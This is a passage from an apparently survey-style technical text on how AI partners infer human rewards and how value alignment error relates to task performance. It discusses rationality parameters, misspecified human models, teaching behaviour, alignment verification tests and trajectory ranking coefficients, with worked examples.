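At β = 5, the human picks something other than the shared ingredient about three times in 500 steps, and one pick of the second-best ingredient multiplies the odds of the true dish by 148. At β = 10, the human picks only the shared ingredient in about 98% of 500-step runs, and in those runs the partner's belief never changes. The partner had the same problem with a large λ in the 2016 experiment.

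The example leaves out teaching, and a human who valued it enough would pick the second ingredient on purpose. But the human in an assistance game teaches only when the lesson gains at least as much reward as it gives up, and it may gain little if the partner's help suits both dishes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the test with a human who ignores the partner's belief. If the partner's belief in the true dish still drops from β = 5 to β = 10, worse teaching can't be the cause. They would also need the spread across runs, since a difference between two 10-run averages could be noise.

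The β test has no task score, so it can't show whether the weaker belief at β = 10 reduced the pair's reward. The two measures seem most likely to disagree in this condition, because a more rational human makes fewer mistakes, which could raise the joint reward even as the partner's error grows.

### When matching a person's values helps

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, test whether a team benefits when a robot takes on a person's priorities. A person searches a series of sites that may contain armed threats. At each one, a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which is safer but slower, and the person decides. The human and the robot each have their own weight w for health relative to time:

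reward = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost

There is no shared true reward here, so the "error" is the gap between the robot's w and the human's. In the simulation, the penalty is 10 in health for meeting a threat without protection and 10 in time for sending the vehicle. If the chance of a threat is p, the average weighted penalty is 10wp for going in unprotected and 10(1 − w) for sending the vehicle. The vehicle is therefore worth sending only when p is above (1 − w)/w, which is impossible if w is 0.5 or less.

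This explains why the size of the gap doesn't determine how much harm it does. For example, a robot with w = 0.5 that judges each site by this rule never recommends the vehicle. That advice is always right for a human with w = 0.1, even though the gap is 0.4. For a human with w = 0.7, the gap is only 0.2, but the advice is wrong at every site where p is above 0.43.

The simulation results follow this pattern. Bhat and colleagues compared a robot that kept w = 0.5 with one that learned and adopted the human's w. The simulated human trusted both robots about equally when the human's w was below 0.5. When it was above 0.5, the human lost trust in the robot with the fixed w but not in the adaptive one. Mismatched values also reduced trust much more when the chance of a threat was 0.7 than when it was 0.3.

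Matching values didn't always produce trust. When the human and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low, because the robot maximized expected reward while the human judged it by the outcome. For example, with w = 0.95 and a 20% chance of a threat, sending the vehicle reduces the reward by 0.5, while going in unprotected reduces it by 1.9 on average. The robot is right to recommend the vehicle, but four times out of five there is no threat and the recommendation looks like a mistake.

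Bhat and colleagues then ran the task with 24 students, using 40 sites, 23 of which held threats. Each student completed three missions, one with each kind of robot. All three robots had to predict how the person would respond to advice, but only two learned the person's w.

| Average result | No learning | Learns w, keeps its own | Learns w and adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
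| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The first three rows differ significantly across the robots. The students also felt they performed better with the robot that adopted their values, but actual team performance did not differ significantly. The performance score combined the remaining health and time using each student's stated priorities.

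The middle column is the most relevant to how inference relates to outcomes. The robot in that column learned the person's values by the same method as the adaptive robot, but it kept giving advice based on its own values. The students trusted it about as little as they trusted the robot that had learned nothing.

The researchers suggest that performance changed little because the students usually had enough information to decide for themselves. That is plausible, since the students saw the threat level and the average search times before each decision. But a non-significant result doesn't show that performance was the same. The averages differ by almost 6 points, and a modest effect could easily fail to reach significance in a study of 24 people.

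*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports this experiment and another in which 30 students worked with robots that started from an estimate of people's values based on earlier participants. Average trust was almost identical for the three robots, at 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72. The students were slightly less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that didn't learn, possibly because its small adjustments made it harder to predict. The starting estimate was already close to most people's values, so learning had little left to correct.

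Matching a person's values therefore helped trust when the task was risky, the robot had no good starting estimate of those values, and the robot acted on what it learned. Neither user study shows how accurate the learned values were. The students set a slider between health and time before each mission. The researchers used that setting to score performance but don't report how close the robot's estimate came to it.

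### Recent assistants report the score without the error

AssistanceZero, a system by Laidlaw and colleagues, has a separate component for goal inference. One output of its neural network predicts the goal house by assigning a probability to each of 10 block types at each of the 1,100 positions in the Minecraft grid. Another output predicts the human's next action. A search procedure uses both predictions to try out possible sequences of moves before the assistant acts.

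The researchers train the goal predictor by minimizing −log b(θ*). This is the log score, so training calculates a value alignment error that is a proper scoring rule. But the tables comparing the assistants contain only task measures, shown here for houses the assistants hadn't seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
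| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning method that learns which actions to take without planning ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that it fails here because it has to learn from a very noisy reward both how to predict the goal and how to act on that prediction.

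Two of their tests come close to showing how inference affects the score. In one, they added a goal-prediction objective to PPO, and their results include five pairs of assistants that differ only in this objective. The assistant with the objective built a smaller share of the house in three pairs and at most 0.6 percentage points more in the other two. Learning to predict the goal didn't help when the method had no planning step that used the prediction. Similarly, the robot that learned people's values without adopting them gained no trust.

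The other test removed a training term that keeps AssistanceZero's goal predictor from overfitting to the most recent houses in its training. The assistant's share of the building fell from 25.2% to 18.1%, and the human's actions rose from 154 to 167. We would expect this if worse inference makes a worse assistant. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and without knowing the predictor's accuracy we can't tell how much worse the inference became.

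The choice of task score matters too. A more capable simulated human completed 90.0% of the house alone and 92.6% with AssistanceZero, but the human's building actions fell from 245 to 179. Completion alone would therefore show little benefit from the assistant's understanding of the goal, even though that understanding saved the human about a quarter of the work.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with 16 people. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With its help, they needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. Several were impressed that after they corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others. This behavior is evidence that the assistant had revised its estimate of the goal, but it doesn't provide an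 error value to compare with the score.

*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, a coach for simulated drone racing that keeps a belief about the learner's skill. The coach aims to improve what the learner can do alone, while the learner wants to do well now, so this isn't an assistance game. In a study with 33 people, learners who trained with the coach cut their lap times by 27.9% on average. The main results cover lap times, failures and questionnaire answers, but again include no figure for how accurate the belief about skill was.

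Such a figure would also need careful interpretation, because the coach infers skill from how quickly the learner passes each gate. If Wang and colleagues compared the coach's estimate of skill with lap times, the two would agree largely because both depend on how fast the learner flies.

### When the two measures move together

The error and the task score should agree when the partner acts on its estimate, its mistakes are large enough to change its actions, and the score depends on those actions. Averaging over many human preferences strengthens the agreement, because a partner with a larger error will then choose the wrong action for more of those preferences. ChefWorld meets these conditions fairly well, since a partner that infers the wrong dish will often choose the wrong ingredient.

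There is still little direct evidence. The 2016 study used a single grid task and found that its measures were only weakly correlated, and the 2026 study compared just four methods. Both used simulated humans. These studies support using the error to predict which of two very different partners will do better on average, but not how much reward a particular partner will earn with a particular human.

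## How much does the result depend on the simulated human?

In most experiments with simulated humans, the simulated human follows the same rule that the partner's human model assumes. Usually this is the exponential rule for a noisily rational human, often with the same β for both. If θ* is also among the partner's candidates, and different candidates lead to different behaviour, the partner's belief will settle on θ* given enough data. A low error shows that the code works and that any approximations are good enough, and it shows how many actions the partner needs. But it is little evidence about people, because the experiment could not have shown the human model to be wrong.

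Suppose that in the office-supplies game the human repeatedly chooses which two items to make, θ* is 0.5, and the partner assumes β = 1. A simulated human who follows the rule picks each of the three options a third of the time, and the partner's estimate settles at 0.5. Now suppose the paperclip machine is closer, so out of habit the human makes (2,0) 60% of the time and each of the other options 20%. The partner's model doesn't include habits, so it treats the extra paperclips as a preference, and its estimate settles at 0.82. More data makes the partner more confident in the wrong answer. After 100 choices, a partner deciding between 0.5 and 0.9 would typically give odds of about 120,000 to 1 in favour of 0.9.

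### How far a mistake about the human can spread

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. Hong and colleagues prove two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging. Their partner picks the θ̂ that makes the observed actions most probable, and they measure the error in this estimate as the squared distance ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². They measure the error in the human model as the KL divergence from the person's real action probabilities to the model's predictions.

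Hong and colleagues' discouraging theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of observed actions. It shows that there is always a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, in every situation and for every θ, but whose reward the partner gets badly wrong. They construct this human by making it overrate a very narrow band of actions around each action the partner observed, only when θ has its true value. The bands are narrow enough that the KL divergence barely changes, but every observed action falls inside one.

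In their example, an action is a number from 0 to 1, and high actions give the most reward when θ is high. The partner sees the human choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, and the human chose 1 because they greatly overrate a narrow range of actions around it.

Under the theorem, the squared error is greater than half the largest squared distance between any two parameters. In general, the bound seems to be at most a quarter of that squared distance, because an estimate of 0.5 for a parameter between 0 and 1 has a squared error of at most 0.25. An error of either size makes the estimate useless.

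Such a human is contrived, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the partner will look. The encouraging theorem rules this out with two assumptions:

- Under the person's real behaviour, θ* is the only parameter that best explains the data.
- The log-probability of each action, seen as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Hong and colleagues require this of both the person's real behaviour and the partner's model.

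Under the second assumption, an action that loses appeal as θ rises can't regain it as θ rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. This assumption can fail, even though it seems mild. Hong and colleagues found an exception in a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

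Under these assumptions,

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the left is over possible datasets, and the one on the right is over the situations the person visits, with θ at its true value.

With unlimited data, the partner prefers θ̂ to θ* because θ̂ fits the behaviour better. No parameter can fit better than the person's real probabilities, so the improvement in average log-probability is at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, moving a distance d from the best fit lowers the average log-probability by at least cd²/2, so d² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

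In the paperclip habit example, the divergence is 0.148 and c is about 1.7 for the partner's model, so the squared error can be at most 0.17. It is actually 0.10. If the partner's model used β = 10, c would fall to about 0.018, and the limit would exceed any error possible in the game. The guarantee is therefore weakest for models in which the human is nearly perfect. Because the guarantee limits the squared error, halving the limit on the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

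### False beliefs about the task

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship with simulated humans who misunderstand their environment. On an 8 × 4 grid, a distant goal is worth 3 and a closer waypoint is worth 1. Lava traps the human, and 30% of moves go in an unintended direction. The partner must infer the goal's value.

Some of these simulated humans underestimate how often moves go wrong, a bias similar to the illusion of control in psychology. They head for the goal past the lava, so a partner that assumes they know the risk overestimates the goal's value. Others are short-sighted and settle for the waypoint, which leads the partner to underestimate the goal's value. In three such grids, the reward error rose with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally.

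They also prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the false belief. But the multiplier is 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)², which in these grids comes to 25,000 times the largest reward, so the bound is too large to be useful.

Hong and colleagues ran a test with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, whose position is θ. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled play and used it as the true human. They then moved the partner's model of the human in steps from near-optimal play towards the imitation, and the reward error fell as the model got closer.

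This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Each improved model was a mixture that already contained the right answer, while a real model of people could get one habit right and another wrong. Pooling also hides the differences between the ten players, and θ was only a single number.

People can also have false beliefs about their AI partner. Someone who thinks the robot already knows the recipe has no reason to demonstrate it, and the robot may infer from the missing demonstration that the person isn't interested in the recipe.

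### Misjudging how reliable the person is

A partner can use the wrong β even if its formula is right. The right value depends on how the person communicates, since steering a robot along a good path is harder than saying which of two paths is better. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, and noted that earlier work often used one fixed β for all types of feedback. They found that overestimating β increases regret much more than underestimating it.

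The office-supplies game shows why. Suppose θ* is 0.9, and the partner's candidates are again 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Human's real β | β the partner assumes | Where the belief settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 |

A human with β = 1 makes two staples by mistake about 12% of the time. If the partner assumes β = 5, one such mistake counts so heavily against 0.9 that the human must choose (2,0) seven times to restore the odds of 0.9 against 0.5. The human makes too many mistakes for that, so the partner ends up certain of the wrong candidate. In the second row, the human chooses (2,0) 98% of the time, and a partner that expects more mistakes still reaches the right answer, but more slowly.

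Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the partner assumes. They also prove that the probability of a suboptimal choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Their remedy is to ask the person to pursue a few rewards that the partner already knows, and to fit β to the results. In simulations, this helped even with some humans who didn't follow the exponential rule, such as short-sighted ones. It didn't help with over-optimistic humans. For some degrees of optimism, no reward combined with the fitted rule came close to reproducing their behaviour.

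Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the partner could choose which kind of feedback to request. A partner that overestimates the value of demonstrations requests too many of them, even though comparisons are more informative when people are unreliable.

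### Options the person never considered

The exponential rule compares the person's choice with everything else they could have chosen, so the partner also needs the right list of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

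Suppose the preferred pack is worth 2 to the shopper and the other is worth 1, with β = 1. The purchase carries no information about the shopper's preference, because they would have bought the only pack they noticed either way. But the robot multiplies its odds that the shopper prefers flashy packaging by e, or about 2.7, after each purchase. Five shopping trips raise those odds from even to 148 to 1.

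Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake on four grids, using randomly drawn lists of possible demonstrations. They measured regret against a partner that knew the human's real list, so it can be negative.

| Can the human make the best choice? | Partner's list compared with the human's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
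| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

In the first two rows, the human gives the same demonstration whichever list they have, so swapping the two lists exactly reverses the regret. The median regret was 0 in every row, so the mistake usually didn't change the partner's behaviour. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst being 24.7. These can happen when the human picks the better of two bad paths and the partner's list contains only that path and better ones. The human then seems to have chosen the worst path available, so the partner infers the opposite of the true reward.

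The simulated human can also overlook paths systematically. In another test, it considered only paths that end at the goal, as people might because the word "goal" suggests an end. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the human demonstrated a long path through lava instead, and the partner's regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list, because the case in the last row arises only when the human has options that the partner left out. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) recommends a short list instead, and proves that underestimating the person's options has a better worst case than overestimating them. A partner that thinks the person had no alternative can't draw a false conclusion from the choice, because it draws none. The proof is stronger support than averages over random lists on four small grids, but a partner that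 follows this advice may learn more slowly.

### Preferences the partner cannot represent

In all these examples, θ* was among the partner's candidates. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, study the case where it isn't, using people's physical corrections of a moving robot. They point out that even a partner that tracks its uncertainty fails here, because it estimates which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is.

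For example, suppose the human cares only about getting red objects, and the paperclips happen to be red. The partner's only features are the numbers of paperclips and staples, so it concludes that the human likes paperclips. When the red material runs out and the staples turn red instead, the conclusion is wrong.

When the true parameter θ* isn't on the partner's list of candidates, value alignment error can't measure the partner's mistake without an extra decision by the evaluator. The partner always assigns θ* zero probability, and the distance from a candidate θ to θ* has no meaning if the two describe different features. The evaluator has to compare the rewards that θ and θ* give each outcome instead. An experiment that draws θ* from the partner's list avoids this problem.

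One sign of this problem is that no candidate explains the behaviour well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac cite Bobu and colleagues for the idea that a robot should lose confidence, and usually not act, when it sees behaviour that is unlikely under every hypothesis. This wouldn't help in the colour example, where "likes paperclips" fits the behaviour perfectly until the colours change. The method described earlier, which infers both the reward and how a person understands a grid, deals with a narrower version of the problem, in which the partner can represent the person's concepts.

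### When the human is teaching

The same action can also mean different things depending on whether the human is trying to inform the partner. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also cross the grass. Suppose the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden at first, and the robot sees a person take the pavement.

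A person who is just walking somewhere takes the pavement half the time if walking on the grass is allowed and always if it isn't. A robot that assumes this, and starts out considering both equally likely, gives a probability of 2/3 to "keep off the grass" after seeing the person take the pavement. A person who is teaching would have crossed the grass to show that it's allowed, so a robot that expects teaching becomes certain from the same observation that the grass is off limits.

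Fisac and colleagues give an example in which a robot infers the human's goal only if it expects the human to teach. In their version of ChefWorld, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. In the second turn, the human waits. A robot that expects teaching infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A robot that doesn't expect teaching sees the same actions and never works out the recipe.

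With four recipes, they calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish.

| Human's β | Ordinary demonstrator and partner | Teaching human and a partner that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These gains are large, but the simulated human in the last column teaches exactly as the partner expects, so the results have the same circularity described above.

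### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac explain why a partner that doesn't expect teaching can get stuck. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side. The other shape, called "wide" here, needs both at the side. The human places one block, then the robot places the last. The reward is 1 for each correct placement and -1 for each wrong one.

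A human who acts as if alone and wants the wide shape always builds at the side. One who wants the L can start in either place, so they build at the side half the time. If the robot's belief in the wide shape is b, seeing a block at the side can raise it to at most

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the inference ceiling mentioned earlier. If b is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.33, so the robot still favours the L and puts the last block on top. If the human builds on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the L. So a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it whenever b is below 1/3.

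Teaching removes the limit on how confident the robot can become. A human who wants the L can build on top without losing reward, so a block at the side can signal the wide shape. A robot that expects this becomes certain after one action if the human is perfectly rational. The gain is smaller with noisier humans. By Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas, if b is 0.2 and the human reasons about a robot with β = 1, the robot's belief in the wide shape after a block at the side is about 0.31 for a human with β = 1, 0.71 with β = 5 and 0.95 with β = 10.

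This reasoning provably gives the best possible joint plan in games where each goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. The method was also tested only in calculations on the block example, without human participants.

### What happens if the human isn't teaching

A robot that expects teaching will also treat actions that weren't meant to teach as lessons. In the block example, a human who wants the L and isn't thinking about the robot builds at the side half the time. When that happens, the robot becomes certain that the human wants the wide shape and completes the wrong structure. The table gives the averages for perfectly rational humans, 20% of whom want the wide shape.

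| Human | Partner | Belief in the true shape | Reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Expects teaching | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Teaches | Doesn't expect it | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Acts as if alone | Doesn't expect teaching | 0.73 | 1.6 |
| Acts as if alone | Expects teaching | 0.60 | 1.2 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the reward follows this order, allowing for ties, in any game with a shared reward. The proof compares each row of the table with the next. When the human teaches, a partner that expects teaching does at least as well as an ordinary one. With an ordinary partner, a human who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't. When the human doesn't teach, an ordinary partner does at least as well as one that expects teaching. It is therefore safer for the partner to wrongly assume that the human isn't teaching than to wrongly assume that they are.

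They then tested this on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Each person crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or dangerous. Some people earned points only for their own path, while others knew that another person would learn from it. When programs based on the two human models replaced the people, a partner that expected teaching was the most accurate with simulated teachers. With real people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary partner, but the difference was not significant.

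Part of the reason is that people don't all teach as the model predicts. The teaching model was a better fit than the ordinary model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. But simulating that mixture lowered the partner's accuracy only to 90%, still above the ordinary partner's, so real people must have differed from the model in other ways that the researchers couldn't identify.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to human cues even when its model is wrong, which gives people more control over the outcome. In the block example, a person who knows how the robot interprets each move can always get the shape they want, but the person in the last row of the table doesn't know this.

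Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate human model may not improve reward inference. A model that mixed ordinary and teaching behaviour predicted people's actions much better than a model of either behaviour alone, but a partner that used it was no better at inferring the reward. They also construct a case, with two possible goals and three actions, in which better prediction makes inference worse. The table shows how often people took each action in nine observations.

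| Goal | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model predicts these frequencies exactly within each goal. A second model swaps the figures for the second goal, predicting action 2 two-thirds of the time and action 3 one-third, which makes the nine observations a quarter as probable as under the first model. Actions 1 and 3 each reveal the goal under both models, so the models' inferences differ only for action 2. After action 2, the first model gives the second goal a probability of 1/2 and the second model gives it 2/3. Two of the three people who took action 2 had the second goal, so the second model assigns a higher joint probability to the true goals (0.148 against 0.125), even though it predicts the actions less well.

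Hong and colleagues prove that a more accurate human model lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. The error itself can still rise as long as it stays below that limit, so the theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward.

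## What can be measured when the human is a real person?

A real person can't tell the evaluator their θ*. Few people could say, for example, how many staples they would trade for a paperclip. Researchers therefore use an assigned goal or the person's stated preferences in place of θ*, or they measure something that doesn't require it.

### Telling people what to want

The simplest stand-in for a person's hidden reward is an assigned goal. Milli and Dragan's data came from people who earned points for crossing coloured tiles, and Ghosal and colleagues asked people to pursue rewards that the partner already knew. The evaluator can then calculate the error just as in a simulation, while the behaviour includes real habits and mistakes. Assigned goals are therefore a good way to test the partner's model of human behaviour.

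The method needs participants who understand the goal and care about it. Payment helps, but it doesn't remove the preferences people already have. Suppose an experimenter pays 9 cents per paperclip and 1 cent per staple, intending θ* to be 0.9. If a participant enjoys making each staple as much as earning another 2 cents, their real weights are 9 and 3, and their θ is 0.75. A partner that infers 0.75 is correct about this person, but the evaluator records an error of 0.15.

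An assigned goal is also clearer than most real ones, and the experimenter usually describes it with the same features that the partner uses. The test therefore can't show whether the partner would cope with someone who hasn't decided what they want, or who cares about something those features don't cover.

### Asking people what they prefer

*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an assigned goal with a stated preference. A robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who assembles pizzas. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but the robot doesn't know how the person wants to work. The person may want the cheese on before the sauce, or no more than two ingredients on the shared workspace at once. Six features describe the order of ingredients and two describe the workspace, so θ is a list of eight weights.

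The same weights apply to both players' actions. The robot can therefore learn from what the person does with the ingredients (implicit feedback) as well as from two buttons that approve or disapprove of its own actions (explicit feedback). The method is called PIE, for Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback. It sorts the available actions into accepted and rejected ones and gives each piece of feedback the probability

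Σ exp(β × reward) over accepted actions / Σ exp(β × reward) over all available actions

When the person acts, they accept the action they choose and reject the alternatives. Approving the robot's action does the same. Disapproval is weaker evidence because it rejects only that action. If the robot had four options, approval leaves one and disapproval leaves three.

Candon and colleagues report the Euclidean distance between θ* and the robot's mean estimate. They also report the conflict percentage, which is the share of the robot's actions that would differ from the best ones if it made a whole pizza using that estimate. Arora and Doshi's warning about counting matching actions applies to this percentage.

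In simulation, each condition consisted of 100 interactions of 10 pizzas each. In the user study, 21 people each chose a preference from a fixed set, talked through hypothetical scenarios to check that they understood it, and made three pizzas. The researchers fitted β for each person from a practice pizza.

| Feedback used | Final error, simulation | Final error, people | Conflict, people |
|---|---|---|---|
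| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |
| Person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |

Using both kinds of feedback had a significant advantage in simulation, but with people the effect of feedback type was not significant (p = 0.07). The button-only error was significantly above the overall average, but the researchers didn't compare the conditions in pairs and advise caution. The best method for people also depends on which of the two measures is used, although a gap of three percentage points is small compared with the standard errors of about six.

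The error with people was more than five times the simulated error when the robot used both kinds of feedback. Some of that gap comes from the set-up. The simulated human pressed the correct button at every step for ten pizzas, whereas people pressed buttons when they chose to, for three pizzas. The simulated human also followed the exponential rule that the robot assumed. Even in simulation, a wrong assumption about β increased the error, which was 0.44 when the robot learned from the buttons alone and assumed β = 0.1 for presses that were always correct.

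The user study can't show whether a better estimate would have helped anyone, because the researchers calculated the estimates afterwards from recorded data.

The stated preference is also only a proxy for θ*. A person who mildly prefers cheese first and one who insists on it would choose the same item from the set, so researchers have to choose the numerical weights. Some participants may have had no opinion about cheese until the experimenter asked for one, which makes the preference close to an assigned goal. The slider between health and time that Bhat and colleagues used records the strength of a preference, but people may not act according to their setting. Evaluators could check this by counting how often participants act against their stated preference.

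### Giving the partner a driving test

Another approach is to examine what the partner would do without estimating how far its θ̂ is from anything. *Value Alignment Verification* compares this to a driving test, a short set of questions that a human can put to any robot. The paper calls a policy π ε-value aligned if

V(best policy, s) − V(π, s) ≤ ε for every situation s

Both values use the human's reward. This condition limits regret from every situation, including those in which the task never starts. The policy described earlier loses 5 from situations that never come up, so it passes only if ε is at least 5.

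For exact alignment (ε = 0), a robot's reward passes if every policy that is best under it is also best under the human's reward. It isn't enough for the human's best policy to be among the robot's best policies, because a reward of zero everywhere meets that condition, and a robot with that reward could do anything.

In the office-supplies game with θ* = 0.9, a robot passes if its θ̂ is above 5/9. At exactly 5/9, it fails because it is indifferent between 90 paperclips and the even split, and might choose the even split. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison between a best action and a worse one gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. Together, the inequalities define a flat-sided region of passing weights, and the tester can drop any inequality that follows from the others. In the office-supplies game, only one remains, so the test is the single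 question "Do you prefer 90 paperclips to 50 of each?"

The number of questions needed depends on which kinds the robot can answer. The researchers prove that any of the first four kinds below allows exact verification if the robot acts optimally for some reward built from the same k features as the human's.

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 |
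| Its reward in a given situation | At most k |
| Its long-run values | At most k × (d + 1), where d is the most situations that can follow one action |
| Its preference between two paths | Enough to cover every remaining inequality |
| Its action in a given situation | Exact verification is impossible |

A robot's actions aren't sufficient evidence because a robot that gives the right answer once might act differently the next time. The researchers therefore tested three rules for choosing which situations to ask about. Asking about situations where a good choice matters most produced many redundant questions. Asking about situations along paths designed to teach the reward was the most accurate of the three.

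All of this assumes that the tester knows the human's reward. With a real person, the researchers instead use the person's preferences between pairs of paths. The test is a small, non-redundant set of these preferences, and the robot passes if its own preferences match. To allow a tolerance of ε, the researchers leave out pairs whose estimated values differ by less than ε.

Researchers tried this in a driving simulator. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only 6 questions, selected from 100 that the simulated human had already answered. Collecting more than 50 preferences improved accuracy very little. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing if half the candidates were aligned.

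A pass also applies only to the environment tested. A robot with θ̂ = 0.6 would pass the office-supplies test but still choose wrongly with the new machine described earlier. The researchers prove that two specially built test environments are enough to verify a rational robot across every environment with the same situations and reward. However, the tester must know the exact reward function and see the robot's whole policy in both test environments.

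### Comparing rankings

A test gives a pass or a fail, which doesn't help to choose between two partners that both fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a graded measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks some paths through a task, the evaluator ranks the same paths by the total reward that a candidate reward function gives them, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

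TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of paths that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the result, and neither does shaping it, provided that all the paths start from the same distribution of situations.

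The paper's driving example has three paths: a safe drive worth 10, staying parked worth 0 and a crash worth −50. People can also rank gambles. For example, a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash is worth 4 under this reward. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than take that gamble. The reward gives the opposite order for that pair but matches the person's ranking on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Changing the reward for a crash gives the following results.

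| Reward for a crash | Value of the gamble | TAC |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 (tied with parking) | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 1 |
| −1,000 | −91 | 1 |

Without the gamble, all four rewards would score 1, because they all rank the crash last. The gamble shows only that the person thinks a crash is worse than −90. To separate −100 from −1,000, the evaluator would need a gamble with a smaller chance of crashing.

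The method needs comparisons that are consistent with one another. The evaluator should also keep some comparisons out of the partner's training data, since otherwise a high score may only mean that the partner fitted the comparisons it was trained on. Human mistakes lower the best possible score. If a person ranks one pair in ten wrongly, even the true reward scores only about 0.8.

Most of the evidence so far concerns engineers who design rewards. In Muslimani and colleagues' study of 11 practitioners, those with access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient selected a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that the coefficient also helped people tuning rewards by hand. Their final rewards produced more successful policies and they felt 30% less mental workload, though they still went through about 40 versions.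 Neither result shows how well the coefficient tracks an AI partner's inference during a shared task.

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, argue that comparing pairs is too coarse to separate good rewards from fairly good ones. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) builds a longer ranking from the same kind of data:

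1. Collect N pairs of paths, each with a preferred path and a rejected one that start from the same situation.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected paths.
3. Estimate from the preferred paths how valuable each action is to an expert.
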